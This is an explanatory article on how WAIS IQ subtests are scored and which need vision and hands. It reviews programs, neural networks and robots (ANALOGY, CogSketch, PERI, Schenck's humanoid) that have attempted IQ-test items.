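# Could AI systems match average humans on IQ tests that require seeing and handling objects?

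## What IQ tests measure and which parts need eyes and hands

An intelligence quotient (IQ) test is a set of mental tasks that an examiner gives under fixed rules to rank a person's performance against that of others the same age. Clinicians use IQ tests when they assess learning disabilities, brain injuries and dementia, and schools use them to decide which pupils need extra help or harder work. The best-known test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). The American psychologist David Wechsler published its forerunner in 1939 and the first WAIS in 1955. According to *Looking Ahead* (2024), a review by psychologists at Northwestern University, Wechsler's test soon overtook the older Stanford–Binet scales in popularity.

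A person who takes the WAIS sits across a table from the examiner for about an hour. In the spoken tasks, the examiner asks what a word means or reads out digits to repeat. For other tasks, the examiner opens a book of pictures, hands over a pencil and a page of symbols, or sets out coloured cubes, and often starts a stopwatch. An AI language model can manage the spoken tasks once somebody types in the questions. To take the whole test as a person does, a machine would also have to see the material through a camera and move it with robot hands, and no machine appears to have done this from start to finish. How far machines are from an average score depends first on how the tasks add up to an IQ and which of them need eyes and hands.

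### How answers become an IQ

Psychologists call the whole set of tasks a battery and each type of task a subtest. Researchers have tested AI models on the fourth edition of the WAIS (WAIS-IV, 2008), which the fifth (WAIS-5, 2024) is replacing. According to *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5*, a comparison by the test's publisher, Pearson, measuring overall IQ takes ten subtests and about 70 minutes in the older edition, and seven subtests and about 45 minutes in the newer one. The seven are Similarities, Vocabulary, Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights, Digit Sequencing and Coding. Examiners can use thirteen more subtests to look more closely at particular abilities. Pearson could have based the new score on ten subtests, two from each of five domains, but explains in *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* that the seven-subtest score tracks general intelligence more closely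 and that the ten-subtest one would have given too little weight to knowledge and reasoning.

A person's raw score on a subtest, the number of points earned, means little until it is compared with norms, the scores of a representative sample of people. The WAIS-5 sample had 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). Using tables for the test-taker's age group, the examiner converts each raw score into a scaled score, which has a population mean of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3. The examiner then adds up scaled scores and converts the sums into index scores, one for each group of related subtests, and into the full-scale IQ. Index scores and full-scale IQ both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

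A specimen in Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) shows the arithmetic for a fictional woman of 70. On Block Design, the subtest with the cubes, she earns 31 raw points, and the table for her age turns these into a scaled score of 11. That is one point above the mean, or a third of a standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{11 - 10}{3} \approx 0.33$$

About 63% of a normal distribution lies below that value, so she is at the 63rd percentile, which means she did as well as or better than roughly 63% of people her age. The same 31 points would earn a scaled score of only 8 against adults aged 20 to 34, or about the 25th percentile. A machine has no age, so whoever scores one has to pick an age group, and the choice can change the result a good deal. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave parts of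 the WAIS-IV to AI models and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

The specimen woman's seven scaled scores add up to 82, where seven exactly average scores would add up to 70. Her full-scale IQ is 111, at the 77th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval of 106 to 116. The interval allows for the fact that a person's score varies somewhat between sittings for reasons unrelated to ability. Pearson labels 111 "above average". For the children's version of the test, Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report* gives 90 to 109 as the range usually considered average, and about half of all people score within it. In everyday talk about IQ, "average" can therefore mean either the midpoint of 100 or this range around it.

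### What each subtest requires

The table below covers the fifteen subtests of the WAIS-IV. It combines task descriptions from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues with Pearson's *Specific Telepractice Considerations by WAIS–IV Subtest*, a guide for examiners testing over a video link to where sound, pictures, a view of the person's hands or a stopwatch is essential. The last column gives the edition in which each subtest normally counts towards the full-scale IQ.

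| Subtest | Task | What the test-taker must perceive | How the answer is given | Timed? | Counts in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explain how two words are alike | Speech | Speech | No | Both |
| Vocabulary | Define words | Speech, print, a few pictures | Speech | No | Both |
| Information | Answer general-knowledge questions | Speech | Speech | No | WAIS-IV |
| Comprehension | Reason about everyday and social situations | Speech | Speech | No | Neither |
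| Block Design | Copy a pattern with cubes | Pictures and objects | Moving cubes | Yes, with bonuses for speed | Both |
| Matrix Reasoning | Choose the figure that completes a pattern | Pictures | Speech or pointing | No strict limit | Both |
| Visual Puzzles | Choose the pieces that make up a shape | Pictures | Speech or pointing | Yes | WAIS-IV |
| Figure Weights | Choose the shapes that balance a scale | Pictures | Speech or pointing | Yes | WAIS-5 |
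| Picture Completion | Find what is missing from a picture | Pictures | Speech or pointing | Yes | Neither |
| Digit Span | Repeat digits forwards, backwards or in numerical order | Speech | Speech | No | Both (in WAIS-5, only the ordering part) |
| Arithmetic | Solve word problems mentally | Speech, a few pictures | Speech, some pointing | Yes | WAIS-IV |
| Letter-Number Sequencing | Put mixed letters and digits in order | Speech | Speech | No | Neither |
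| Coding | Copy symbols according to a key | Printed symbols | Writing | Yes | Both |
| Symbol Search | Decide whether a target symbol is in a row | Printed symbols | Marking with a pencil | Yes | WAIS-IV |
| Cancellation | Mark every target shape on a page | Printed shapes | Marking with a pencil | Yes | Neither |

The WAIS-5 drops Picture Completion and Cancellation and adds five subtests. In Running Digits, the test-taker listens to digits and answers aloud. In Naming Speed Quantity, the test-taker names small quantities as fast as possible. Set Relations tests deductive logic with pictures, and Symbol Span tests memory for designs and their positions. Only Spatial Addition involves handling objects. The examiner briefly shows two grids, one after the other, and the test-taker works out the answer from memory and lays counters on an empty grid. None of the five counts towards the full-scale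 IQ unless it replaces a missing subtest.

Pointing hardly counts as a hand skill, since a person can usually say the number of the chosen picture instead. Of the seven subtests in the WAIS-5 full-scale IQ, four present the problem visually (Block Design, Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights and Coding). Two of these, Block Design and Coding, also require hands, and both are timed. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested AI models, they left out Block Design because it requires handling real cubes. They also left out Coding, Symbol Search and Cancellation because they saw no way to give them to a model while staying faithful to the human procedure. Without a processing speed score, they could not calculate a full-scale IQ for any model.

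### Block Design

PhenX Toolkit's *Spatial Reasoning*, an entry in a catalogue of research measures, lists Block Design as proprietary and available only under licence, and examiners have to keep test-takers from copying the material. The pattern described here is therefore invented.

The materials are nine identical cubes and a book of printed red-and-white patterns. *Visuospatial cognition in acute unilateral peripheral vestibulopathy*, a study of patients with a disorder of the balance system, describes each cube as having two solid red faces, two solid white faces, and two faces divided diagonally into red and white halves. Pearson still sells the set as "Kohs" blocks, after the psychologist who devised the test. A cube set square to its neighbours can look six different ways from above: red, white, or divided in any of four orientations. Four cubes in a two-by-two square can thus make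 6⁴ = 1,296 different patterns, and nine cubes in a three-by-three square can make about ten million.

The examiner first shows the test-taker the different sides of the cubes. For the first few items, the examiner builds a model. After that, the test-taker has only a printed pattern, which lies flat on the table and which they may not turn. The examiner presents the cubes in a prescribed way, so that nobody begins with a helpful arrangement, and then starts the stopwatch.

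Suppose the pattern looks like a red roof above a wall whose left half is red and whose right half is white. The test-taker has to see that the picture consists of four squares: two divided faces on top, with their red halves sloping down towards the outer edges, a solid red face at the lower left and a solid white one at the lower right. According to *Looking Ahead*, the person then holds part of the pattern in mind while choosing a cube, finds the right face, turns the cube to the right orientation, puts it in place, compares the result with the picture, and repeats the cycle with the next cube. If one of the roof pieces is a quarter-turn out, the design is wrong, even though every cube shows the right kind of face. The rules allow any order, so nine cubes can be placed correctly in 362,880 orders, though people in practice use only a few.

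Time limits differ between editions. *Visuospatial characteristics of an elderly Chinese population* reports that the WAIS-R, an earlier version of the adult test, allowed 60 seconds for a four-cube pattern and 120 seconds for a nine-cube one. The WISC-IV, the children's version from 2003, gives bonus points for speed. On its six hardest items, according to *Specific and shared cognitive predictors of drawing and block building*, a correct design earns 7 points within 30 seconds, 6 points up to 50 seconds, 5 points up to 70 seconds and 4 points up to 120 seconds. A slow design can therefore still earn most of the points, but in a short form of the test used in *Age-group differences in speech identification despite matched audiometrically normal hearing*, any design completed after the cutoff scored zero.

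Speed bonuses matter less for an ordinary test-taker than their share of the points suggests. In the version that the balance-disorder study used, the maximum is 48 points without bonuses and 66 with them, so just over a quarter of the points depend on speed. Pearson's specimen examinee earned 31 points with bonuses and would have had 28 without. Both totals convert to a scaled score of 11, because the norms for the second total also leave bonuses out. A machine that builds accurately but slowly is therefore more at risk from the hard time limit than from missed bonuses.

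Samuel Kohs introduced the test in 1920 with 17 patterns, each made from four to sixteen cubes, in more colours than today's red and white. He scored accuracy, time and the number of moves. *Looking Ahead* reports that Max Hutt proposed a scoring method around 1930 that dropped the count of moves, and that Wechsler cut the number of patterns and colours so that the test would fit into a larger battery. Kohs believed that the test measured general intelligence without depending on language, because a person has to break a whole into parts and put it together again, and he cited its correlation with the Binet scales as support. Wechsler called it the best single predictor in his battery.

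Psychologists today usually describe Block Design more narrowly, as a test of spatial visualization that also draws on working memory and planning. *Looking Ahead* cites research that links scores to everyday spatial tasks such as arranging furniture and packing boxes. But the score also depends on how well a person can use their hands. *Neurocognition, cerebellar functions and psychiatric features in spinocerebellar ataxia type 34*, a report on patients with a disease that impairs movement, used the score without time bonuses because it comes closer to isolating the spatial reasoning of someone who moves slowly.

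### Coding and Symbol Search

The key at the top of a Coding page pairs each digit with a simple symbol. In an invented version, 1 might go with a small hook, 2 with two dots and 3 with an upside-down T. The rows below the key contain digits with an empty box under each, and the test-taker has two minutes to fill in as many matching symbols as possible, in order. Each box is easy, so the score depends on how quickly the person can look up a pairing, begin to remember it and write the symbol. Pearson's sample examinee completed 62 boxes, about one every two seconds, which put her at the 63rd percentile for her age.

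Symbol Search also lasts two minutes but takes less writing. Each row has two target symbols on the left and a group of symbols on the right. If one of the targets appears in the group, the test-taker marks it; otherwise, they mark a "no" box. Some wrong choices look similar to the targets, and the WAIS-5 score report separately counts how often the test-taker picks a rotated version of a target.

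Both subtests exist only on paper, even though Pearson offers much of the battery on tablets. A robot taking them faces problems that have little to do with symbols, such as gripping the pencil, pressing with the right force and keeping within a small box. Software that receives a clean image of the page and returns a list of answers avoids these problems, but it is doing a different task from the one the 2,020 people in the norm sample did.

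### The general factor and the place of motor skill

Adding up scores for defining words and stacking cubes would make little sense if the two had nothing in common. In people they do. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, lies behind it. In the simplest version of his idea a person's standardized score on subtest *i* has two parts,

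$$x_i = \lambda_i g + u_i$$

where $u_i$ covers whatever is peculiar to that subtest, including luck, and the loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the subtest depends on g. The correlation between any two subtests is then the product of their loadings. If Vocabulary had a loading of 0.8 and Block Design one of 0.7 (invented figures), they would correlate at 0.56. Researchers work backwards, from the correlations they observe to the loadings. So g is a statistical inference about differences between people, and nobody measures it directly. Whether the inference carries over to machines depends on measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same ability in the same way in two groups.

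Similar subtests correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so one factor does not account for everything. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell distinguished between fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which depends on what they have learned. His student John Horn added other broad abilities, including visual processing and speed. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the results in three layers, with g at the top, a handful of broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Other psychologists later merged Carroll's scheme with Cattell and Horn's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, although Horn, unlike Carroll, did not believe in g.

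The five domains of the WAIS-5 correspond fairly closely to broad abilities in this model. Verbal comprehension corresponds to crystallized ability, while fluid reasoning, visual-spatial ability, working memory and processing speed each correspond to a broad ability of their own. The WAIS-IV combined fluid and visual tasks in a single Perceptual Reasoning Index. It is still unclear whether the new arrangement gives a truer picture of intelligence, and Sattler Publisher, which publishes textbooks on cognitive assessment, has called for more research before a final judgment.

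Motor skill is a marginal part of the model. Recent versions by Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew include a broad psychomotor ability, with narrow components such as finger dexterity, steadiness and aim, but no Wechsler index measures it. In the model's terms, Block Design mainly tests visual processing and Coding mainly tests processing speed, and people use their hands to give the answers. Examiners can treat the subtests this way because most adults can easily pick up a cube and draw a simple symbol, so motor skill explains little of the difference in their scores. When someone can't do these things easily, examiners have alternatives, including a Nonmotor Index for people who cannot use their hands. Similarly, a robot that sees the pattern correctly but drops the cube would score low because of poor motor skill, which the subtest was never meant to measure.

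### What "match average humans" can mean

In the loosest sense, matching average humans means getting a full-scale IQ of 100. On the WAIS-5, that takes seven scaled scores that add up to about 70. The points can be spread in any way, so an AI system, like a person, can make up for a low score on block-building with a high score on vocabulary.

A stricter meaning is average performance on every subtest. Many people with a normal IQ would not meet this standard. The specimen examinee has an IQ of 111, but her scaled scores include a 9 on Digit Sequencing and a 7, at the 16th percentile, on Symbol Span. Meeting the stricter standard also doesn't always guarantee an average full-scale IQ. A system that scores 8 on all seven subtests is at about the 25th percentile on each, equivalent to an index score of 90 and just inside the average band. But the scores sum to only 56, and if the conversion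 in the specimen report works roughly the same way below the mean as above it, the full-scale IQ is about 87, which is outside the band. Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, Fourth Edition* explains that few people are equally far from the mean on every subtest, so someone who is gets a more extreme total than any of the parts.

An official IQ of 100 reflects human time limits, because the people in the norm sample worked under them, but a laboratory testing a robot can easily let it take as long as it needs. A robot that correctly copies a nine-cube pattern in ten minutes has shown that it can perceive and build the pattern, but an examiner would still give it zero for exceeding the time limit. Pearson's *Telepractice and the WAIS-5* treats even a much smaller change, testing a person over a video link, as a deviation from the standard procedure, because the company collected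 its norms face to face. Saying that a machine has average human ability under human time limits is therefore a stronger claim than saying that it gets an average number of items right. The stronger claim can be made about the full-scale score or about each subtest separately.

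## Programs written to solve IQ test items

Computer scientists have been writing programs to solve particular kinds of IQ test item since the early 1960s. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty of them, half of which had appeared since 2011. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and in many the programmers had written in part of the solution beforehand. How to interpret their scores depends on how much of each item the programmers prepared by hand, and for picture items they often interpreted the pictures for the program. Today, people usually test AI systems by giving the items to a general model that wasn't built for them.

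### ANALOGY

Thomas Evans wrote the program ANALOGY to answer questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?", which appeared on an American test for college freshmen. In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964), Evans works through an item in which figure A is a triangle with a rectangle inside it and a dot above it. In figure B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Figure C is a Z inside a larger closed shape, with a dot above the shape.

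Evans gave the program each figure as a list of coordinates, not as a picture, so the triangle was three corner points joined by lines of zero curvature. The first half of ANALOGY used these numbers to split each figure into parts and calculate how the parts were related. To find out whether the rectangle was inside the triangle, for example, it ran a line from a point on the rectangle to the edge of the drawing and counted how many times the line crossed the triangle. An odd number meant the rectangle was inside. The first half also worked out which shapes could be turned into which others by rotation, reflection or a change of size.

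The second half looked for a rule that turned A into B, in this case "remove the dot and move the inner shape out to the left". It then tried to apply the rule to C and each of the five answers. It rejected two answers at once because they had the wrong number of parts. For each of the other three, the program removed details from the rule until the rule fitted both pairs of figures, and it chose the answer whose rule kept the most detail. This was the figure with the Z to the left of the larger shape. Everyone Evans had asked also chose that figure.

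Evans estimated that his program, ANALOGY, could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 analogy items on a typical test, though he had not yet given it a complete one. The median score for college-preparatory pupils ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. If the estimate was right, ANALOGY was about as good as these pupils at finding the rule once somebody had converted the drawings into coordinates. Evans was still doing the conversion by hand, but he thought a fairly simple line-tracing program could do it from a scan.

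### Questions typed in as text

Forty years later, Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, reported near-average IQs for a program of about 960 lines. The program searched each typed question for keywords. If it found words such as "next" and "number" followed by a row of digits, it checked whether the digits formed a sequence common in IQ tests, such as an arithmetic progression or the Fibonacci series, and calculated the next term. Another routine handled items like "wi..nt", where the missing letters finish one word and begin another. It tried the possibilities in a word list until one worked (here "de", for "wide" and "dent").

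The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only about 60 on two others. It did well on tests that relied on mathematics and logical patterns and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a format that the program could read. The program could not process pictures, so they gave it 1/*n* of a point for every picture question with *n* choices, the average score from guessing. They discuss nine kinds of question but list seven as not yet implemented, and they do not show how many points came from each kind. The tests came from books and websites, and Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, doubt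 that anyone had normed them carefully.

The design is also an example of what Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues call the "big switch", in which a small program identifies the kind of question and passes it to a specialized routine. Programmers can add a routine for every familiar kind of question, but the program still fails on an unfamiliar one. Dowe himself later argued, with Hernández-Orallo, that IQ tests are not suitable for machines.

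Ohlsson and colleagues used a normed test, the third edition of Wechsler's scale for children aged about four to seven. They licensed the real items and gave the five verbal subtests to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected from web users. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer" or "a saw is used for cutting". The software treats the database as a table, with a row for each concept and a column for each thing that might be true of it, and compresses the table so that similar concepts get similar entries.

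ConceptNet could not process questions as an examiner would word them, so Ohlsson's team wrote just under 500 lines of code to handle them. The code recognized the form of a question, reduced it to a few concepts, looked these up in the compressed table and returned the highest-scoring fact of a suitable kind. For a "why" question, it accepted only facts with relations such as "causes" and "used for". The team wrote a separate routine for colour questions, because without it the system answered "blue" to almost all of them.

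ConceptNet earned scaled scores of 13 on Vocabulary and Similarities, 10 on Information, and 7 on Word Reasoning (guessing a concept from clues) and Comprehension against the norms for children who had just turned four. The standard verbal IQ uses Vocabulary, Information and Word Reasoning. These three scores add up to 30, the same as three average scores of 10, so the verbal IQ was 100. The same answers earned 88 against the norms for five-year-olds and 72 against those for seven-year-olds. The choice of subtests also mattered, since the system was at the 79th percentile for four-year-olds on its best three subtests and at the 21st on its worst three.

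The results were also less stable than a child's would be. After a minor update enlarged the database by about 5%, the Similarities score fell from 19, the highest possible, to 13. When the system was given the clues that an animal lives in Africa, is a big yellowish-brown cat and has a mane if it is male, its five best answers were "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". Ohlsson and colleagues conclude that the IQ of 100 does not mean that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They did not attempt the other half of the test, which consists of drawing, puzzle and memory tasks.

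Still, their experiment was harder than Evans's in one respect. Evans wrote his program for a single kind of item, while the people who built ConceptNet had almost certainly never thought about the items on a Wechsler test.

### A matrix item in CogSketch

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test whose items are all like those in the Wechsler Matrix Reasoning subtest. Scores on it predict scores on many other tests, including verbal and mathematical ones. *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) describes a model that takes the 60-item standard version. The model uses CogSketch, which describes the spatial relations in a drawing, and the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies by matching the relations in two descriptions.

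To protect the real test, Lovett and Forbus invented their own examples. One is a three-by-three grid with the last cell missing and eight possible answers. In the top row, an arrow is first to the left of a circle, then inside it and then to its right, and it makes a quarter-turn clockwise each time. The bottom row begins the same movement with a rectangle and a trapezoid. The model solves the item as follows:

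1. It describes each cell. The first contains an open shape and a closed shape, and the closed one is curved, symmetrical and to the right of the open one. The model has no concept of "arrow" or "circle".
2. It compares neighbouring cells in the top row, matches the shapes and records what changes: one shape moves from the left of the other to the inside and then to the right, turning as it goes.
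3. It does the same for the middle row.
4. It compares the two records. If their similarity is above 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, it keeps what they have in common as the rule. Here they match perfectly. If they didn't, the model would try other descriptions, such as a plain list of the shapes that every row must contain.
5. It matches the rectangle with the arrow and the trapezoid with the circle, and applies the rule. The missing cell should have the rectangle to the right of the trapezoid, a quarter-turn on from its last position. The model picks the answer closest to this description.

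When the model cannot work out the missing cell in advance, it puts each of the eight answers into the gap and chooses the one that makes the bottom row most like the other rows. It solved nine items this way and 43 by predicting the answer. It solved another four, which show one large pattern with a piece cut out, by looking for a repeating texture.

The model's total of 56 out of 60 put it at the 75th percentile for American adults, equivalent to an IQ of about 110. The norms dated from 1993, and scores on the test tend to rise over time, so the percentile would probably have been lower compared with adults in 2017. Lovett and Forbus also gave the 36 harder items to Northwestern University students, who averaged 30, which corresponds to about 54 on the whole test.

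As with ANALOGY, people did some of the visual work. The researchers redrew every item in PowerPoint, with a separate shape for each object, so that CogSketch did not have to work out where one object ended and the next began. They also marked where the cells and the answers were. In one item, they replaced dashed lines with grey ones because CogSketch could not recognize dashes. They left out the final item, which requires arithmetic, and counted it as wrong.

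But the model did more of the visual work than ANALOGY did. It grouped similar objects by itself, and when two cells did not match, it broke the shapes into edges and recombined them. The researchers had already used nearly the same descriptions in their models of geometric analogies and odd-one-out puzzles. The score is therefore good evidence that one method of comparing relations is enough for above-average matrix reasoning, provided that the model is given clean, separate objects.

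Programs without such descriptions scored lower. *A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* reports 33 to 38 correct answers on the same 60 items for a program that transformed and combined the images themselves. The two programs also reasoned differently, so the gap of about 20 items does not measure how much the redrawing helped.

### Neural networks and the answer-choice flaw

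In the late 2010s, researchers began to train neural networks on matrix puzzles instead of programming the solution method themselves. Training takes far more puzzles than any published test contains, so they generated the puzzles by computer. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced a dataset called Procedurally Generated Matrices. Its puzzles apply rules, such as a steady progression, to the number, position, colour, size and type of shapes and lines.

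The networks worked from pixels, so nobody had to describe the shapes for them. They still had some help, because each puzzle came as sixteen separate images, eight from the grid and eight possible answers (*Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, 2020). A person has to find these on a page. DeepMind's most successful network, the Wild Relation Network, compared each answer with the panels of the grid in pairs and scored how well everything fitted together.

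The network solved 62.6% of the puzzles, where guessing would give 12.5%. It solved 68.5% of puzzles with one rule and 44.5% of those with three. Among the one-rule puzzles, it got 80.1% right when the rule concerned the number of shapes but only 26.4% when it concerned their size, though an average person does not have such trouble noticing that shapes get bigger.

None of these percentages can be converted into an IQ, because the dataset has no norms. The network had also trained on puzzles from the same generator, whereas people who take Raven's test are supposed to be new to it. *Analogical and Relational Reasoning with Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) notes that early versions of the network generalized poorly from one set of puzzles to others.

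As a check, the DeepMind researchers trained a second network on the answer choices without the grid. It got 22.8% right, so the choices contained some clues to the answer, but far too few to account for the main result.

In RAVEN, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, the choices revealed much more about the right answer. The generator made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. Suppose the right answer is a large dark triangle, and two of the wrong answers have another shape, two another size and three another shade. Of the eight choices, six are then triangles, six are large and five are dark. A network can pick the large dark triangle by combining the most common shape, size and shade, without seeing the question. It can learn to do this without being programmed to, since training rewards any pattern that leads to the right answer. A high score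 on the original RAVEN therefore does not show that a network found the rule in the grid.

Other researchers repaired the dataset by generating new wrong answers. One version offers all eight combinations of two shapes, two sizes and two shades. Each shape, size and shade then appears in exactly four choices, so a network that sees only the choices should do no better than the 12.5% it would get by guessing. Another version, RAVEN-FAIR, derives some of the wrong answers from other wrong answers, so they are no longer all direct variations on the right one.

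*Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests* (2020) used RAVEN-FAIR and the DeepMind dataset for a stricter task, in which a network had to draw the missing panel. Many drawings can be correct, because a rule about a shape's position does not determine its size or colour. This makes the results harder to score, but a network that draws its answer cannot exploit a list of answer choices.

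## Robots that have attempted IQ test items

Evans's ANALOGY and Lovett and Forbus's matrix model worked from drawings that people had prepared, and neither had to pick anything up. Only two laboratories appear to have given IQ-type items to a physical robot. In the early 2000s, one built a robot arm that copied Block Design patterns. Between about 2010 and 2013, the other used a humanoid robot to solve puzzles made from jars, cylinders and other objects. A third group, led by Maithilee Kunda at Vanderbilt University, has studied Block Design with simulations and cameras but not a robot.

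As of October 2026, no published report seems to describe a newer robot attempting Block Design, Object Assembly (a jigsaw-like subtest in older Wechsler editions), tangrams, or a pencil-and-paper subtest such as Coding. This gap is weak evidence about what today's robots could do, because researchers usually test them on other tasks.

### PERI

In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute presented the robot PERI (Psychometric Experimental Robotic Intelligence). They and their colleagues wanted PERI to master the Wechsler scale one subtest at a time, as part of their argument that AI research should aim to pass established mental tests.

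PERI's arm had five joints, one fewer than an arm needs to hold an object in any position at any angle. Its pneumatic gripper had two fingers, which could only be fully open or closed around an object. A black-and-white video camera supplied the pictures. PERI also had loudspeakers for speaking and commercial dictation software for listening. A large program written in Lisp controlled the whole system.

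For Block Design, PERI began by recording the size of each cube and the colours on its faces. It then worked as follows:

1. It took in a picture of the pattern.
2. It treated the whole pattern as one piece and checked whether any cube face matched it. If none did, it divided the pattern into two pieces, then three, and so on, until every piece matched a face on an available cube.
3. It chose a piece of the pattern, found an unused cube with the right face, and used the arm to turn the cube and put it in place.
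4. It repeated the third step until the pattern was complete.

For a four-cube pattern like the red roof and half-red wall described earlier, the division should stop at four squares. According to Bringsjord and Schimanski, PERI could work out any pattern, including all those on the WAIS, in under a second of computing time, and then build it.

The researchers could not publish the real items, so they illustrated the method with a commercial puzzle. The player has to arrange four cubes, whose 24 faces are all different, so that touching edges have the same colour. The researchers reported that PERI solved the puzzle within seconds of examining the cubes, while a clever person might need several minutes to half an hour. The puzzle normally comes without a picture to copy, so they assumed a given target to make it resemble Block Design.

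The computing time is the least impressive part of the result, because a program can match each square of a red-and-white pattern separately against the six possible views of a cube. Once the program has divided the picture correctly, a nine-cube pattern takes at most 54 comparisons. Moving the cubes is harder for a robot, but Bringsjord and Schimanski did not report how long the arm took, how often it dropped or misplaced a cube, or what scaled score PERI would have earned. The WAIS-R allows 120 seconds for nine cubes, which would give the arm about 13 seconds per cube. PERI is evidence that a robot could build Block Design patterns more than twenty years ago, but not that it could do so as fast as an average person.

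PERI also had more help than a person gets. An examiner explains the task and shows the test-taker the cubes, whereas the researchers programmed PERI in advance with the procedure described above. The procedure worked with any solid pieces that fitted the gripper, but it was only for copying patterns. In 1987 Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein had objected to IQ tests for machines on the grounds that a programmer has to prepare the machine for each task, because nobody can simply tell it what to do. Bringsjord and Schimanski replied that the objection fails against a test as broad as the WAIS, which includes questions about everyday life in ordinary conversation. Their reply defends the WAIS as a goal, but PERI had not yet passed the conversational part.

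The same project produced software for Raven's matrices that used a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements. The researchers said it never failed, even on items that were new to it. They did not explain how the printed figures became logical statements, and choosing an answer did not require the arm. They next planned to attempt Picture Arrangement, in which the test-taker arranges jumbled pictures to tell a story. The software would look for a proof that one picture could follow another under formal rules about plots and characters. The WAIS has since dropped this subtest.

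### A humanoid that shakes, drops and listens

Ten years later, *Intelligence tests for robots* (Schenck, 2013) described a humanoid robot at Iowa State University that solved three kinds of puzzle: pairing objects, continuing a sequence and completing a matrix. Schenck called this the first attempt to solve intelligence-test tasks with a robot, although PERI came earlier. He took no items from published IQ tests, but copied their form using real objects instead of pictures. He left out verbal tasks because no robot at the time could understand language, and memory tasks because computers have so much memory that the results would mean little.

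The robot sat at a table and had a head, a torso, cameras, microphones, and two seven-jointed arms with three-fingered hands. Sensors in the arms measured the turning force at each joint 500 times a second. The robot used these measurements as its sense of touch. For example, lifting a heavy cylinder took more force than lifting a light one. The right hand also had touch-sensitive pads, but the puzzle-solving software did not use them.

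An experimenter placed one object at a time on a marked spot. The robot then performed ten movements on it: grasp, lift, hold, shake, rattle, drop, tap, poke, push and press. The arm followed the same preset path for every object, and the experimenter put the object back when a movement such as dropping displaced it. For the pairing task, the robot repeated all ten movements ten times on each of 48 objects, for a total of 4,800 movements over about 20 hours.

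The robot handled and sensed the objects. Software solved the puzzles afterwards from the recordings, so the robot never put two matching objects side by side or placed an answer in a gap.

### How the software compared objects

Schenck uses the word "context" for a combination of a movement and a sense, such as the sound of dropping or the force of pushing. In the pairing experiment, the software first turned each recording into a string of symbols, each standing for one of 36 typical sounds or patterns of force. It then lined up two strings and calculated how well they matched, with an algorithm that biologists also use to compare genetic sequences. To allow for variation between repetitions, it averaged over every pairing of a recording of object *i* with a recording of object *j*:

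$$s^{c}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X^{c}_i|\,|X^{c}_j|}\sum_{a \in X^{c}_i}\sum_{b \in X^{c}_j} \mathrm{sim}(a,b)$$

Here $X^{c}_i$ is the set of recordings of object *i* in context *c*. The tests used five recordings of each object, so every similarity score was the average of 25 comparisons. The software then combined the contexts into an overall similarity,

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{c} \alpha_c\, s^{c}_{ij}$$

where the weights $\alpha_c$ add up to 1. They could be equal, or larger for contexts that had already proved useful.

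The lab had used a similar method in 2010 for odd-one-out puzzles. Jivko Sinapov and Alexander Stoytchev had the robot handle 50 household objects, and the software then picked the object in each group of four that was least like the other three. It was always right when the other three were drink cans, but when they were containers with something inside, even the best context gave the right answer only 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

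### Pairing and ordering

The pairing task used objects from Montessori schools, where children learn by handling specially designed materials. Each set had two groups of six objects, and each object in one group matched an object in the other in a hidden property: the force needed to press a button, the noise of the contents, or the weight. The software paired the two objects that were most like each other and least like the rest, removed them, and repeated this with the remaining objects.

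Pairing the objects at random gets one of the six pairs right on average, or 16.7%. The table shows some of the scores Schenck reports for single contexts.

| Set | Movement | Sense | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure cylinders | Press | Joint force | 97.5% |
| Pressure cylinders | Press | Sound | 80.7% |
| Sound cylinders | Drop | Sound | 89.3% |
| Sound cylinders | Press | Sound | 82.3% |
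| Sound cylinders | Shake | Sound | 60.3% |
| Sound cylinders | Rattle | Sound | 51.3% |
| Weight cylinders | Push | Joint force | 94.3% |
| Weight cylinders | Shake | Joint force | 87.7% |
| Weight cylinders | Lift | Joint force | 50.7% |
| Weight cylinders | Hold | Joint force | 18.8% |

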